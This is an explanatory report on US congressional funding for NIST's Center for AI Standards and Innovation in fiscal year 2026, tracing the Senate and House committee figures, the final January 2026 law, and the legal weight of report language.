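# Senate appropriations for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, fiscal year 2026

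## The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, and how Congress funds it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government office that tests AI models for risks to national security. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, and was called the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025. For fiscal year (FY) 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $6 million for CAISI. The final agreement between the House and Senate, in January 2026, allowed up to $10 million. Both figures are in documents that accompany spending bills, not in the law itself, which limits how far they bind NIST.

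### Origin and funding before the renaming

The Biden administration created AISI in November 2023 to carry out duties that the president's executive order on AI had given the Commerce Department. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that it aimed to reduce the risks of AI models, with attention to watermarks that would help people tell synthetic content from real, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on safety evaluations of their major models.

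The source of the institute's money was unclear at first. In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish the institute, according to Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*, a repost of a news story from that month. The amount appears in the explanatory statement for the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024 (Public Law 118-42). In an explanatory statement, House and Senate negotiators divide an act's large sums into smaller ones and give agencies directions. President Biden signed the act on 9 March 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Division C of the act was that year's CJS bill, the annual spending bill for the Commerce and Justice Departments, the science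 agencies and some related bodies.

The words "up to" made $10 million a ceiling, and the money was not extra. AISI drew on the same account as NIST's laboratories, Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS). *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal 2024), a set of slides by the acting director of NIST's Program Coordination Office, shows that the account's total rose from $953.0 million in FY2023 to $1,080.0 million in FY2024. But directed projects, the earmarks that members of Congress assign to named outside recipients, grew from $62.5 million to $222.8 million, so the part left for the laboratories fell from $890.5 million to $857.2 million. NIST planned to take the institute's $10 million out of this smaller sum by reprogramming, which means moving money from one activity to another within an account. The full $10 million would have been about 1.2 percent of the laboratory budget and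 would have left less for other laboratory work.

The institute also received money from outside the CJS bill. Nihill and Alder reported in *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* (July 2024) that the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, was supporting the institute. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) approved transferring $5.7 million into STRS for the project "Pioneering AI Safety for a Smarter Future", according to a budget document in OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*.

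For FY2025, the Biden administration asked Congress for an increase of $47.7 million for AI research, testing and standards at NIST, part of it for the institute (NIST, 2024). That August, the computing researchers' association CRA (2024) reported that the Senate committee's FY2025 bill allowed up to the requested level for this work, including AISI. The bill never became law.

Congress instead passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, usually at the previous year's level. Most such laws last weeks or months, but this one, Public Law 119-4 of 15 March 2025, covered all twelve regular spending bills until the end of the fiscal year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* (2025), it generally repeated the amounts and conditions in the FY2024 acts and dropped that year's earmarks. Congress wrote no committee report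 or explanatory statement for it.

As a result, AISI did not get the requested increase, and no new document repeated the $10 million ceiling. The old explanatory statement still gave some indication of what Congress wanted, but the Congressional Research Service considers it unclear how far agencies follow such statements under a full-year continuing resolution. NIST seems to have stayed near the old figure. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) reported flat laboratory funding of $857.2 million and a plan to invest $10.0 million of it in AI. The 2024 slides had listed $10.0 million for the launch of AISI. The 2025 slides list the same amount for AI research, testing methods, guidance and "gold standards" without naming the institute, so it may include work done elsewhere in NIST. By then NIST had also lost about 420 employees through voluntary departures and cuts among probationary staff.

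### The announcement of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn AISI into CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He also promised that commercial AI would remain secure to "our national security standards".

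Under the plan CAISI would be industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems and for joint research on them. The department gave it six tasks:

- It would work with other parts of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards.
- It would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may endanger national security. These tests would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples.
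- It would assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition in AI.
- It would look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence arising from the use of adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other covert behavior.
- It would develop evaluation methods and run tests with other agencies, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.
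- It would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

The office stayed in NIST, as Burkhardt (2025), the agency's acting director, repeated to its outside advisory committee a week later in *NIST Announcements*. It would keep testing models, and developers would still take part voluntarily. Its name and stated priorities changed. Nextgov singled out the campaign against foreign regulation as a new international focus for the office, which had earlier talked with allied governments about a level playing field for companies. The six tasks omit watermarking, which Kelly had stressed.

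Observers disagreed about how much the rebranding changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described a turn away from the word "safety" and toward rapid development, but called the office's main role "more or less the same" because it would still evaluate models and serve as industry's contact. The article presented the decision as one of several cases in which the Trump administration had continued Biden-era AI activities under different rhetoric.

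The next day, Paulo Carvao (2025) wrote in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School that the administration had confirmed its commitment to AI standards but moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because the secretary would both hold AI to national security standards and free innovators from them. A month later, Carvao (2025) called the new name "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities". He wrote that AISI stood for long-term risk mitigation and public accountability, while CAISI stood for innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

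These two readings conflict less than they seem to, because FedScoop compared lists of tasks, which overlap heavily, while Carvao wrote about what the tasks are for. A press release is weak evidence on either point, since it commits no money and a secretary can revise it at will.

### The path of the money

Each year, NIST drafts a budget, the Commerce Department adjusts it to the secretary's priorities, and OMB adjusts it to the president's. The president then sends Congress a request. For FY2026, he requested $832.0 million for all of NIST, compared with the $1,157.0 million enacted for FY2025, according to Szakal.

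The House and Senate appropriations committees each write a version of the CJS bill, starting in a subcommittee. Each committee publishes a report with its bill to explain the amounts and tell agencies how to use them. The two chambers then have to agree on one text, either through a conference committee (a temporary panel of members from both) or by sending amendments back and forth. A conference committee produces its own report. Without a conference, negotiators may put an explanatory text in the *Congressional Record* instead (Aherne 2023, *Appropriations Report Language*). The bill becomes law when the president signs it.

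Before NIST can spend the money, it must draft a plan for dividing it. The Commerce Department and OMB review the plan, which then goes to Congress for approval. In the FY2025 continuing resolution, Congress gave agencies 45 days to submit these plans. Because there was no explanatory statement, the plans were the main written record of how agencies would divide their accounts. In a letter of 27 May 2025, Representative Rosa DeLauro and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the two appropriations committees, complained that several plans were late and that some left out funding levels for hundreds of programs. In June, more than eight months into the fiscal year, congressional approval of the plans was still marked as an estimate on Szakal's timeline. Agencies do not usually publish the plans.

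Work on different budget years overlaps. In June 2025, NIST was waiting to settle its FY2025 spending and preparing to plan for FY2027, while Congress had already received the FY2026 request. If Congress has not finished appropriations by 1 October, it can pass a short continuing resolution, and OMB then typically releases money in proportion to the number of days covered.

### How far report language binds NIST

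CAISI has no line of its own in the law. It is funded from STRS, a lump-sum appropriation, which is a single amount that an agency may use for several purposes. A line-item appropriation pays only for the object it names. *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), the standard guide to the difference, from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses two Justice Department appropriations to show how far practice has moved. For 1905, Congress gave the department a separate $3,000 for stationery. A century later, it gave the department $124.1 million for "administrative expenses". Congress does most of the dividing of such broad sums in committee reports and explanatory statements, which are usually the only places to find a figure for an office as small as CAISI.

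According to GAO, limits on a lump sum that appear only in an agency's budget request or in the legislative history do not legally bind the agency. They bind if Congress writes them into the appropriations act or if another statute restricts the spending. Committee reports and explanatory statements count as legislative history. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* explains that the reason is constitutional. A bill must pass both chambers in identical form and go to the president, and the chambers do not vote on the reports.

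GAO's leading decision, from 1975, concerned a fighter aircraft. Congress had given the Navy a lump sum of slightly over $3 billion for research and development. In the conference report, negotiators set aside $20 million of that for a combat fighter, on condition that the Navy adapt the aircraft the Air Force had chosen. The Navy instead picked a McDonnell Douglas design and admitted that it had departed from the report. LTV Aerospace, a losing competitor, protested. GAO held that the Navy had broken no law, because Congress had left the condition out of the act.

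The Supreme Court took the same view in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) recounts that the Indian Health Service ran a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest for several years. It paid for the program from a yearly lump sum, and no statute required it to. In 1985 the service closed the program and moved the resources to a national one. The justices ruled unanimously that courts could not review such a choice, and that committee report language about how Congress expects an agency to spend money is not legally binding.

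The legal scholar Matthew Lawrence disputes the ruling's claim that courts had traditionally refused to review how agencies divide lump sums. He found no such tradition before the case, and traces the argument to a last-minute suggestion by the government's lawyer at the oral hearing. His objection concerns whether a court may hear a challenge at all. Even if he is right, a challenger would still need to identify a legal duty, and a committee report does not create one.

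A later dispute shows how strictly courts distinguish an act from its accompanying text. The FY2013 act gave the FBI $500,000 to review how it had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, but the requirement to report its findings to the appropriations committees appeared only in the explanatory statement. When campaigners sued over what they saw as omissions in the report, a court dismissed the case, finding that the act funded a review but did not require a report.

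Congress can make text in an explanatory statement binding by referring to it clearly enough in the act, a technique called incorporation by reference. GAO decided in 2008 that agencies had to follow parts of an explanatory statement because the act itself referred to them. The usual general clause is weaker. Section 4 of the FY2024 act, for example, gave the explanatory statement "the same effect" as a conference committee's joint statement (Congressional Record, 2024), which is not law either. The Congressional Research Service concludes that a clause of this kind probably incorporates nothing, in which case section 4 did not make AISI's $10 million a legal limit.

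Agencies mostly comply anyway. The budget scholar Allen Schick, whom GAO quotes, says they do so because the next round of appropriations is always less than a year away. A committee that feels ignored can cut the agency's money or move its instruction into the next act, where it is legally binding. Justice Souter warned in *Lincoln* that an agency that ignores congressional expectations risks "grave political consequences". Appropriations acts also often require agencies to notify the committees before they reprogram money above a set amount or eliminate a program, and the amounts in the explanatory statement are usually the baseline for deciding what counts as a change.

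For CAISI, the wording of the figure matters as much as its legal status. "No less than" $10 million would set a minimum, and NIST would have to explain any shortfall to the committees. "Up to" $10 million sets only a maximum, so NIST could spend half that amount or less and still comply with the negotiators' text.

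## The Senate committee's bill and report, July 2025

The Senate Appropriations Committee started from a presidential request that would have cut NIST deeply and gave no figure for CAISI. In early May 2025, the administration published a budget outline that proposed cutting $325 million from NIST. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the outline did not appear to address the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) later put the request for the whole agency at $831.9 million.

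The administration asked for $707.2 million for STRS, the account that pays for CAISI. It proposed to drop the $222.8 million of earmarks in the FY2024 law and to cut another $150.0 million from NIST's own programs. Of that $150.0 million, $125.5 million would have come from the laboratories, a cut of 17 percent to their budget line. The whole account would have lost 579 positions. NIST requested no program increases. It listed AI among its priorities and justified the cuts partly as a way to concentrate on AI and quantum science. But the chapter on STRS does not mention the institute under either of its names or set a separate amount for AI, so the senators had no proposed CAISI figure to accept or change.

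### How the bill left committee

The committee took up its own CJS bill on 10 July. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, chaired the subcommittee that drafted it, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was its senior Democrat. Moran called the bill "as close to being normal" as the committee's past work, Axios (2025) reported, and Van Hollen praised its investments in science. An early tally was 21 to 6 in favor.

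A dispute over the FBI's headquarters then stopped the bill. The Trump administration wanted to move the bureau into the Ronald Reagan Building in Washington instead of Greenbelt, Maryland, the previously approved site. Van Hollen offered an amendment barring federal money for a move anywhere but Greenbelt. The committee adopted it 15 to 14, with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, joining the Democrats. Space Foundation's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Markup* (2025) says Republicans switched their votes on the bill to "no" as a result, while Axios reported switches in both parties. Susan Collins, the committee's chair, called a recess without setting a date to resume.

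The committee returned to the bill on 17 July. Moran said he had no personal objection to Van Hollen standing up for his state, but the bill had to be able to win 60 votes on the Senate floor, according to Space Foundation's *Full Committee Markup of Military Construction, Veterans Affairs and Commerce, Justice, Science* (2025). He moved to strike the Greenbelt amendment and won, again by 15 to 14. The committee then approved the bill 19 to 10, which Bloomberg Government's *Senators Advance Funding Bills Despite FBI Headquarters Rift* (2025) described as the end of a week-long impasse. Van Hollen, who had helped write the bill, voted against it. All fifteen Republicans voted for it, along with four Democrats: Jeanne Shaheen, Chris Coons, Martin Heinrich and Jon Ossoff.

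The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of CAISI. None of the amendments that Space Foundation lists from the two meetings concerned AI, and the drop from 21 votes to 19 came after the dispute over the FBI.

### The bill text and the STRS account

CAISI's funding appears only in the committee's report. The Commerce title of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *S. 2354* (2025) contains all of NIST's appropriations but mentions neither CAISI nor AI. It provides a single sum of $1,006,628,000 for STRS, with no deadline for spending it. From this sum, NIST may move up to $9 million to its Working Capital Fund and spend up to $5,000 on official receptions. It must also spend $149,469,000 on directed projects, in the amounts listed in a table in the committee's report, and may not transfer that money to any other purpose.

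The condition on directed projects incorporates the table of earmarks by reference, so the table would have been binding if the bill had become law. The committee did not include a similar clause for CAISI's $6 million.

The earmarks also account for the whole increase in STRS.

| STRS, in millions of dollars | Total | Directed projects | Left for NIST's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 law | 1,080.0 | 222.8 | 857.2 |
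| FY2025 law | 857.2 | 0 | 857.2 |
| FY2026 request | 707.2 | 0 | 707.2 |
| FY2026 Senate committee | 1,006.6 | 149.5 | 857.2 |

The committee thus held NIST's own programs at the same cash level for a third year. The committee's *Bill Summary*, written from the Democratic side, says that the bill rejects the $150 million cut and provides "$1 billion to spur research advances". The bill does reject the cut, but the $1 billion includes the earmarks, without which the figure is about $857 million. The majority's announcement, *Senate Committee Approves FY 2026 Commerce, Justice, and Science Appropriations Bill* (2025), highlights $1.6 billion for NIST as a whole. That total was $447.6 million above the FY2025 level, but about nine-tenths of the increase was earmarks for research and construction. Neither document mentions CAISI.

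The $6 million for CAISI was 0.6 percent of the recommended STRS total and 0.7 percent of what remained after earmarks. Earmarked projects received about 25 times as much as CAISI. The committee also rejected the administration's proposed $150 million cut to NIST's own programs, and this may have mattered more to CAISI than the $6 million. CAISI shares staff, facilities and expertise with NIST's laboratories, and the cut would have made it much harder for NIST to spare $6 million for AI testing.

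### Six million dollars, or six million more?

Senate Report 119-44, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), provides $6,000,000 for CAISI "to further expand its critical work in AI" and to advance research, standards and testing. It provides an additional amount, equal to the FY2024 level, for "NIST AI-research base activities". The committee put the CAISI money under the heading "AI Safety Testing and Evaluations", keeping the word "safety" six weeks after Lutnick announced its removal from the office's name.

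These two sentences allow two readings. In the first, $6 million is CAISI's whole budget for the year. "Its" most naturally refers to NIST, so the work to be expanded is NIST's, and CAISI is the part of NIST that will expand it. The base money then pays for AI research elsewhere in NIST. On this reading, the committee recommended 40 percent less than the FY2024 ceiling of $10 million, which is hard to reconcile with an expansion.

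In the second reading, the $6 million is added to what CAISI already had. If the FY2024 level for base activities includes the money for AISI, the office could receive up to $16 million, 60 percent more than the old ceiling. The words "further expand" and "in addition" fit this reading better than the first. NIST's own usage does too, since Szakal described the $10.0 million planned for AI in FY2025 as "base STRS funding", though not all of it was necessarily for the institute.

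The committee's wording elsewhere in the report favors the first reading. When it added to the existing budget for a network of ocean sensors run by another Commerce agency, for example, it gave a total of at least $43.5 million and noted that this was $1 million above the FY2024 level. It gave no such comparison for CAISI or, in the STRS section, for carbon dioxide removal, which received $7 million, slightly more than CAISI.

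The text is ambiguous, however, because the committee put no dollar figure on the base activities and did not say whether they included AISI. The flat account is consistent with either reading, since NIST could have found an extra $6 million by cutting laboratory work that the committee had not protected. In 2026 NIST gave CAISI's existing level as $11.0 million, which matches neither reading, and by then House and Senate negotiators had replaced the committee's recommendation with their own.

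The committee stated the amount without the qualifiers that weakened the FY2024 figure. It used "up to" and "no less than" for other programs but not for this one, so $6 million was the sum it expected NIST to spend, rather than a maximum or minimum. Section 505 of the bill would have given that expectation some support by requiring agencies to notify the committee 30 days before moving more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever was less, between programs, projects or activities. If CAISI counted as one of these, the threshold for a $6 million budget would have been $300,000. The committee also told NIST to submit a detailed spending plan for its highest-priority laboratory programs, which could have shown how NIST understood the figure.

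### The instructions on AI

The committee used three main verbs in its instructions: "directs" for what NIST is told to do, "encourages" for what it may choose to do, and "supports" for work the committee approves of that NIST is doing or might do. None of them creates a legal duty, but an agency that ignores a direction has more to explain at the next budget hearing than one that ignores an encouragement. The table sorts the main AI instructions by verb and compares them with the tasks that the Department of Commerce listed for CAISI in June.

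| Verb | What the committee asked of NIST | In Lutnick's plan for CAISI? |
|---|---|---|
| Directs | Give priority to evaluating, auditing and red-teaming AI capabilities that could cause large-scale catastrophic harm | Partly: tests for "demonstrable risks" to national security |
| Directs | Assess advanced models from foreign adversaries, including China | Yes |
| Directs | Publish regular unclassified assessments of AI capabilities worldwide and the security risks | Assessments yes, publication no |
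| Directs | Coordinate model evaluations with agencies, universities and industry | Yes, except for universities |
| Directs | In work on gene synthesis, give priority to tools that guard against pandemic pathogens | Only biosecurity in general |
| Encourages | Build the capacity to test the most capable models before release | Testing yes, timing no |
| Encourages | Continue writing guidance and benchmarks for harmful capabilities | Largely: guidelines on AI security |
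| Encourages | Hold a prize competition on detecting synthetic content, and study AI-enabled fraud | No |
| Supports | Continue testing models for accuracy, robustness and interpretability | Not specifically |
| Supports | Maintain a national database of synthetic content and develop standards for disclosing such content | No |

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws, for example by trying to make it help with a weapon. The committee was pleased that NIST had asked the public how to design such exercises for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It then directed NIST to "continue these workstreams". That phrase seems to include the guidance and benchmarks that the committee had only encouraged two sentences earlier, so it is unclear how strong the direction is.

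The committee and Lutnick largely agreed on what CAISI should test for, and both named cybersecurity and biosecurity. Lutnick's third example was chemical weapons, and the committee added nuclear and radiological risks. They differed more on how much evidence of a danger CAISI should need before investigating it. Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks", while the committee gave priority to capabilities "with the potential to cause large-scale catastrophic harm". The two standards may overlap, since a test can demonstrate that a model gives useful help with a pathogen long before anyone is harmed. But for speculative work, such as testing whether a model could evade human control, an official could cite Lutnick's wording as a reason to leave it out or the committee's as a reason to include it.

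The committee's most demanding request in practice was for testing before release, but it used a weaker verb for this than for its other requests. It encouraged NIST to build the capacity for such tests and to "work towards" them with industry partners during FY2026. A test that finishes before a model is public gives the developer time to fix what the testers find, but it requires early access, secure computers and people who can work to the company's schedule. The committee did not set a number of models to test or a date by which testing should begin, and it gave NIST no power to demand access. This is consistent with Lutnick's plan, which relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick did not specify in his list whether tests should take place before or after release.

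The committee's requests come closest to Lutnick's plan on Chinese models, which the plan already covered. Lutnick had mentioned backdoors and the committee did not, though its broader request to assess national security risks would cover them. The committee went further on method, asking for secure testing environments and ways to compare foreign models with domestic ones. It also wanted NIST to track what drives AI performance, including computing power, access to data and better algorithms. That work is closer to economic and technical intelligence than to testing a single model, and NIST would need information it could not get from a model's answers.

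The direction to publish is probably the easiest for outsiders to check. Lutnick promised "unclassified evaluations", which means only that they would not use secret information. CAISI could still keep the results to itself or share them only with developers. The committee wanted regular assessments that would inform policymakers, but it did not define "regular". Elsewhere in the NIST section it did set a deadline, asking for a briefing on quantum sensing within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Without a deadline for the assessments, NIST could publish one and describe it as the first of a series.

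The committee also kept parts of the Biden-era program that Lutnick had left out. It asked for AI evaluations to follow national priorities for "trustworthy and responsible AI development", and it wanted the prize competition to test how well watermarks and other labels survive tampering. It did not mention Lutnick's campaign against foreign regulation in its AI passages. The closest equivalent is a separate paragraph on new technologies in general, which keeps funding for international standards work at the FY2024 level so that NIST can "maintain global leadership", whereas Lutnick had spoken of American "dominance".

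The committee addressed all of these instructions to NIST. It named CAISI only when it provided the $6 million, and it did not divide that sum among the tasks or say which ones CAISI should carry out. For instance, NIST could have given the synthetic content work to its Information Technology Laboratory and reserved CAISI's money for security testing. It could also have spent the $6 million on guidelines and standards and postponed pre-release testing, since the committee listed research and standards among the purposes of the money and only encouraged the tests.

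## The House version and the final law, September 2025 to January 2026

The House Appropriations Committee finished its CJS bill eight weeks after the Senate committee. It voted 34 to 28 on 10 September 2025, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, from the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy. The committee's report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (House Report 119-272, 2025), followed two days later and allows up to $10 million for CAISI.

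### What the House committee wanted from CAISI

The Senate committee had put its $6 million under a heading about AI safety. The House committee used the heading "Evaluation of Chinese and U.S. AI Capabilities" and gave the money one purpose, to test frontier models (the most capable at a given time) from both countries for capabilities that matter to national security.

The committee directed NIST to measure the capabilities of leading Chinese models, compare them with American ones and look for vulnerabilities in advanced models. An office with access to the models and a good set of tests can do all of this. The committee also wanted estimates of the gap between the two countries, forecasts of likely and plausible Chinese capabilities, and an assessment of Chinese attempts to exploit American models to speed up China's own progress. One way to do that is distillation, which means training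 one model on another's answers. Testing can only partly answer these questions, because forecasts also depend on chips, money and research staff, and much of the evidence of exploitation would be in American companies' usage records.

The committee gave NIST 90 days from the bill's enactment to report on the resources, staff and operational capability it would need to evaluate models that China develops or that entities under its control use, and to assess how American models compare with them. The report was to go to the House Appropriations Committee, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The report could fill a gap in the budget process, since the administration had sent Congress no figure for CAISI and the two committees had chosen their own.

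In a separate paragraph on safety more broadly, "AI Advancement", the committee directed NIST to continue developing voluntary standards and testing methods for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The work was to include evaluating models for transparency, developing AI testing agents (probably AI programs that test other systems) and "highlighting the importance of pre-deployment testing". The paragraph has no dollar figure. It also does not mention CAISI, so NIST could give the work to another of its laboratories.

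The same is true of the committee's smaller requests on AI. It directed NIST to write voluntary guidance for federal agencies that adopt AI systems and encouraged research on detecting AI-generated audio. It also encouraged NIST to consider setting up a center or consortium for interoperable AI standards, which is odd because NIST already had a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The committee seems to have thought of CAISI mainly as a testing office.

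The House committee allowed more for CAISI than the Senate committee had, but much less for the laboratories around it. It recommended $980.0 million for STRS, which it described as an increase of $122.8 million over FY2025. But $271.6 million of that was for outside research projects, leaving $708.4 million for NIST's own programs, a cut of about 17 percent from FY2025 and within about $1 million of the president's request. NIST would have had to fund CAISI while shrinking most of its other work, which would have been a strong reason to keep CAISI's funding well below the ceiling.

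### Shutdown, agreement and votes

FY2026 began without a CJS law, and the longest government shutdown in US history followed. Congress ended the shutdown in November with a continuing resolution that ran until 30 January 2026.

House and Senate negotiators released their agreement on 5 January. It combined the CJS bill with the energy and water bill and the interior and environment bill in one package, H.R. 6938. The negotiators did not use a conference committee. Instead, Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, was to put an explanatory statement in the *Congressional Record*.

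The House allowed no floor amendments to the bill. Members had submitted 40 to the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, and none of those listed on the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6938* (2026) page concerned NIST or AI. The same page shows that the negotiators revised the CJS part of the explanatory statement on 7 January, the day before the House vote. The rule for the debate let Cole insert explanatory material until 9 January, the day after the vote. Members voted only on the bill and could not amend the statement.

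The House passed the package by 397 votes to 28 on 8 January, and the Senate by 82 to 15 a week later, according to LegiScan's *US HB6938* (2026). President Trump signed it on 23 January as Public Law 119-74, almost four months into the fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) puts the total for CJS agencies at $82.6 billion, close to the FY2025 level of $82.4 billion and far above the $67.4 billion that the administration had requested. The White House nevertheless urged members to vote for the package.

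### The final figures for AI

In the explanatory statement, as quoted by the budget analysis service Federal Budget IQ, negotiators provided "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's ongoing AI research and measurement science. They wrote that "up to $10,000,000 is to expand on" NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

The $10 million is probably part of the $55 million. The negotiators set a minimum for NIST's AI efforts and then immediately said what up to $10 million "is to" do for those efforts, which reads more like setting aside part of that minimum than adding to it. The wording leaves some doubt, and if the amounts were separate, the text would allow for $65 million or more in all.

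The difference matters most if NIST spends less than the maximum on CAISI. If NIST gives CAISI $4 million and that money is part of the $55 million, it still has to spend at least $51 million on AI elsewhere in the agency to reach the minimum. If CAISI's money is separate, NIST can use the other $6 million for any laboratory work. In both cases, the negotiators set a minimum for AI research at NIST but only a maximum for CAISI.

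| | Senate committee, July 2025 | House committee, September 2025 | Final agreement, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount for CAISI | $6 million | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| Purpose of CAISI's money | Research, standards and testing | Evaluating Chinese and US frontier models | Apparently research, standards and testing |
| AI research across NIST | FY2024 level for base activities, in addition to CAISI's money | No less than the FY2025 level | No less than $55 million, probably including CAISI's money |
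| STRS total | $1,006.6 million | $980.0 million | $1,249.2 million |
| Directed projects in STRS | $149.5 million | $271.6 million | $405.3 million |
| Left for NIST's own programs | $857.2 million | $708.4 million | $843.9 million |

The negotiators took the ceiling from the House committee, along with its phrase about expanding NIST's AI efforts through CAISI, but they appear to have returned to the Senate committee's broader statement of purpose. Under the House wording, NIST would have struggled to justify using CAISI's money to write security guidelines or to help industry with voluntary standards, both of which were on Lutnick's list of tasks. Under the broader wording, it can pay for those as well as for tests of Chinese models.

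It is less clear that CAISI gained from the change in the amount. The Senate committee expected NIST to spend $6 million. "Up to $10 million" allows two-thirds more but sets no minimum. It is also the ceiling negotiators set for AISI in FY2024, and inflation has since reduced what that amount can buy.

### What the law itself requires

The act's paragraph on STRS does not mention CAISI or AI. The text in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) gives the account $1,249,239,000 in a single sum and sets aside $405,331,366 for directed projects. It also permits NIST to provide local transportation for students in its summer research program.

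The money in the account stays available until NIST spends it, so despite the late start, NIST did not have to rush to use CAISI's share before the fiscal year ended on 30 September. NIST could also keep some of the money for a later year.

Other parts of the same act contain binding spending instructions. Congress required the International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, to use at least $16.4 million to enforce trade duties on Chinese goods. It also required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to use about $4.9 billion for the purposes and in the amounts listed in tables in the explanatory statement. Those tables are binding because the act incorporates them by reference. In the STRS account, Congress incorporated only the table of directed projects, so a university with an earmark in that table has a legal claim on NIST's budget that CAISI lacks.

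Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, told the House that the package would rein in the administration by setting precise amounts for projects that it was "bound by law to carry out". Her description fits the earmarks and the ocean agency's tables well, but not CAISI's $10 million.

Section 4 of the act links the explanatory statement to the law in almost the same words as in FY2024. The $10 million ceiling therefore has recognized standing with the appropriations committees but is not a legal limit.

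In its report, the House committee explained how it expected to enforce such amounts. It described the reprogramming process as based on "comity", or mutual respect, between Congress and the executive branch. If agencies did not show that respect, the committee said, it might write detailed limits into law and take away their freedom to move money. It also expected at least 15 days' notice before an agency eliminated a program or reorganized, relocated or renamed an office, which seems to cover any plan to close CAISI or move it out of NIST.

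### Which instructions survived

The committees' instructions continued to apply without the negotiators having to repeat them. The National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) reproduces the opening of the CJS part of the explanatory statement, which sets out this rule. Unless otherwise noted, language in House Report 119-272 and Senate Report 119-44 "carries the same weight" as language in the statement, and agencies should comply with it unless the statement or the act specifically addresses the matter "to the contrary". The negotiators added that when they repeated some committee language for emphasis, they did not mean to cancel the rest. COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), written for social scientists, interprets the rule the same way.

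Under this rule, the new amounts replaced the Senate committee's $6 million and both committees' formulas for AI research across NIST. The amounts did not contradict either report's instructions to NIST about what to test, study or publish on AI, so those instructions carried over.

| Subject | Surviving Senate instruction | Surviving House instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Directs NIST to give priority to tests for large-scale catastrophic harm | Directs continued work on voluntary standards and test methods for alignment, safety and risk mitigation |
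| Chinese models | Directs NIST to assess adversaries' models and publish regular unclassified assessments | Directs NIST to compare Chinese and US models, estimate the gap and assess attempts to exploit US models |
| Testing before release | Encourages NIST to build the capacity for it | Directs NIST to highlight its importance |
| Synthetic content | Encourages a prize competition and supports a national database | Encourages research on detecting AI-generated audio |
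| Resources for CAISI's tests | None | Directs a report within 90 days |
| Federal agencies' use of AI | None specific to CAISI's work | Directs NIST to write voluntary guidance |

Neither committee ordered NIST to test a model before its release. The House committee used the stronger verb, but the task was only to "highlight" the importance of such tests, which NIST could do in a publication without running any. The Senate committee only encouraged NIST to prepare for them.

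The instructions on Chinese models are firmer because both committees used the word "directs" and their requests are compatible. NIST can use the comparisons the House committee wanted in the public assessments the Senate committee wanted. But the House committee did not ask NIST to publish its estimates of the gap or its forecasts, and some of that work may draw on information NIST cannot release.

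The House committee's detailed requests probably still applied, even though its purpose for the money had been replaced by a broader one. The negotiators had said that only a specific contradiction would remove committee language, and a broader purpose that includes testing does not contradict a request for particular tests. An official who wanted to do less could argue, weakly, that the requests lapsed with the committee's purpose, because the committee had introduced them with the words "in undertaking this assessment", meaning the evaluations that the $10 million was to pay for.

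The requirement for a 90-day report also remained. The report was due on 23 April 2026, counting from the president's signature. The opening of the negotiators' statement asks agencies to send any reports the committees requested to both the House and Senate appropriations committees, so the Senate committee would apparently receive a copy even though the House committee had not listed it as a recipient.

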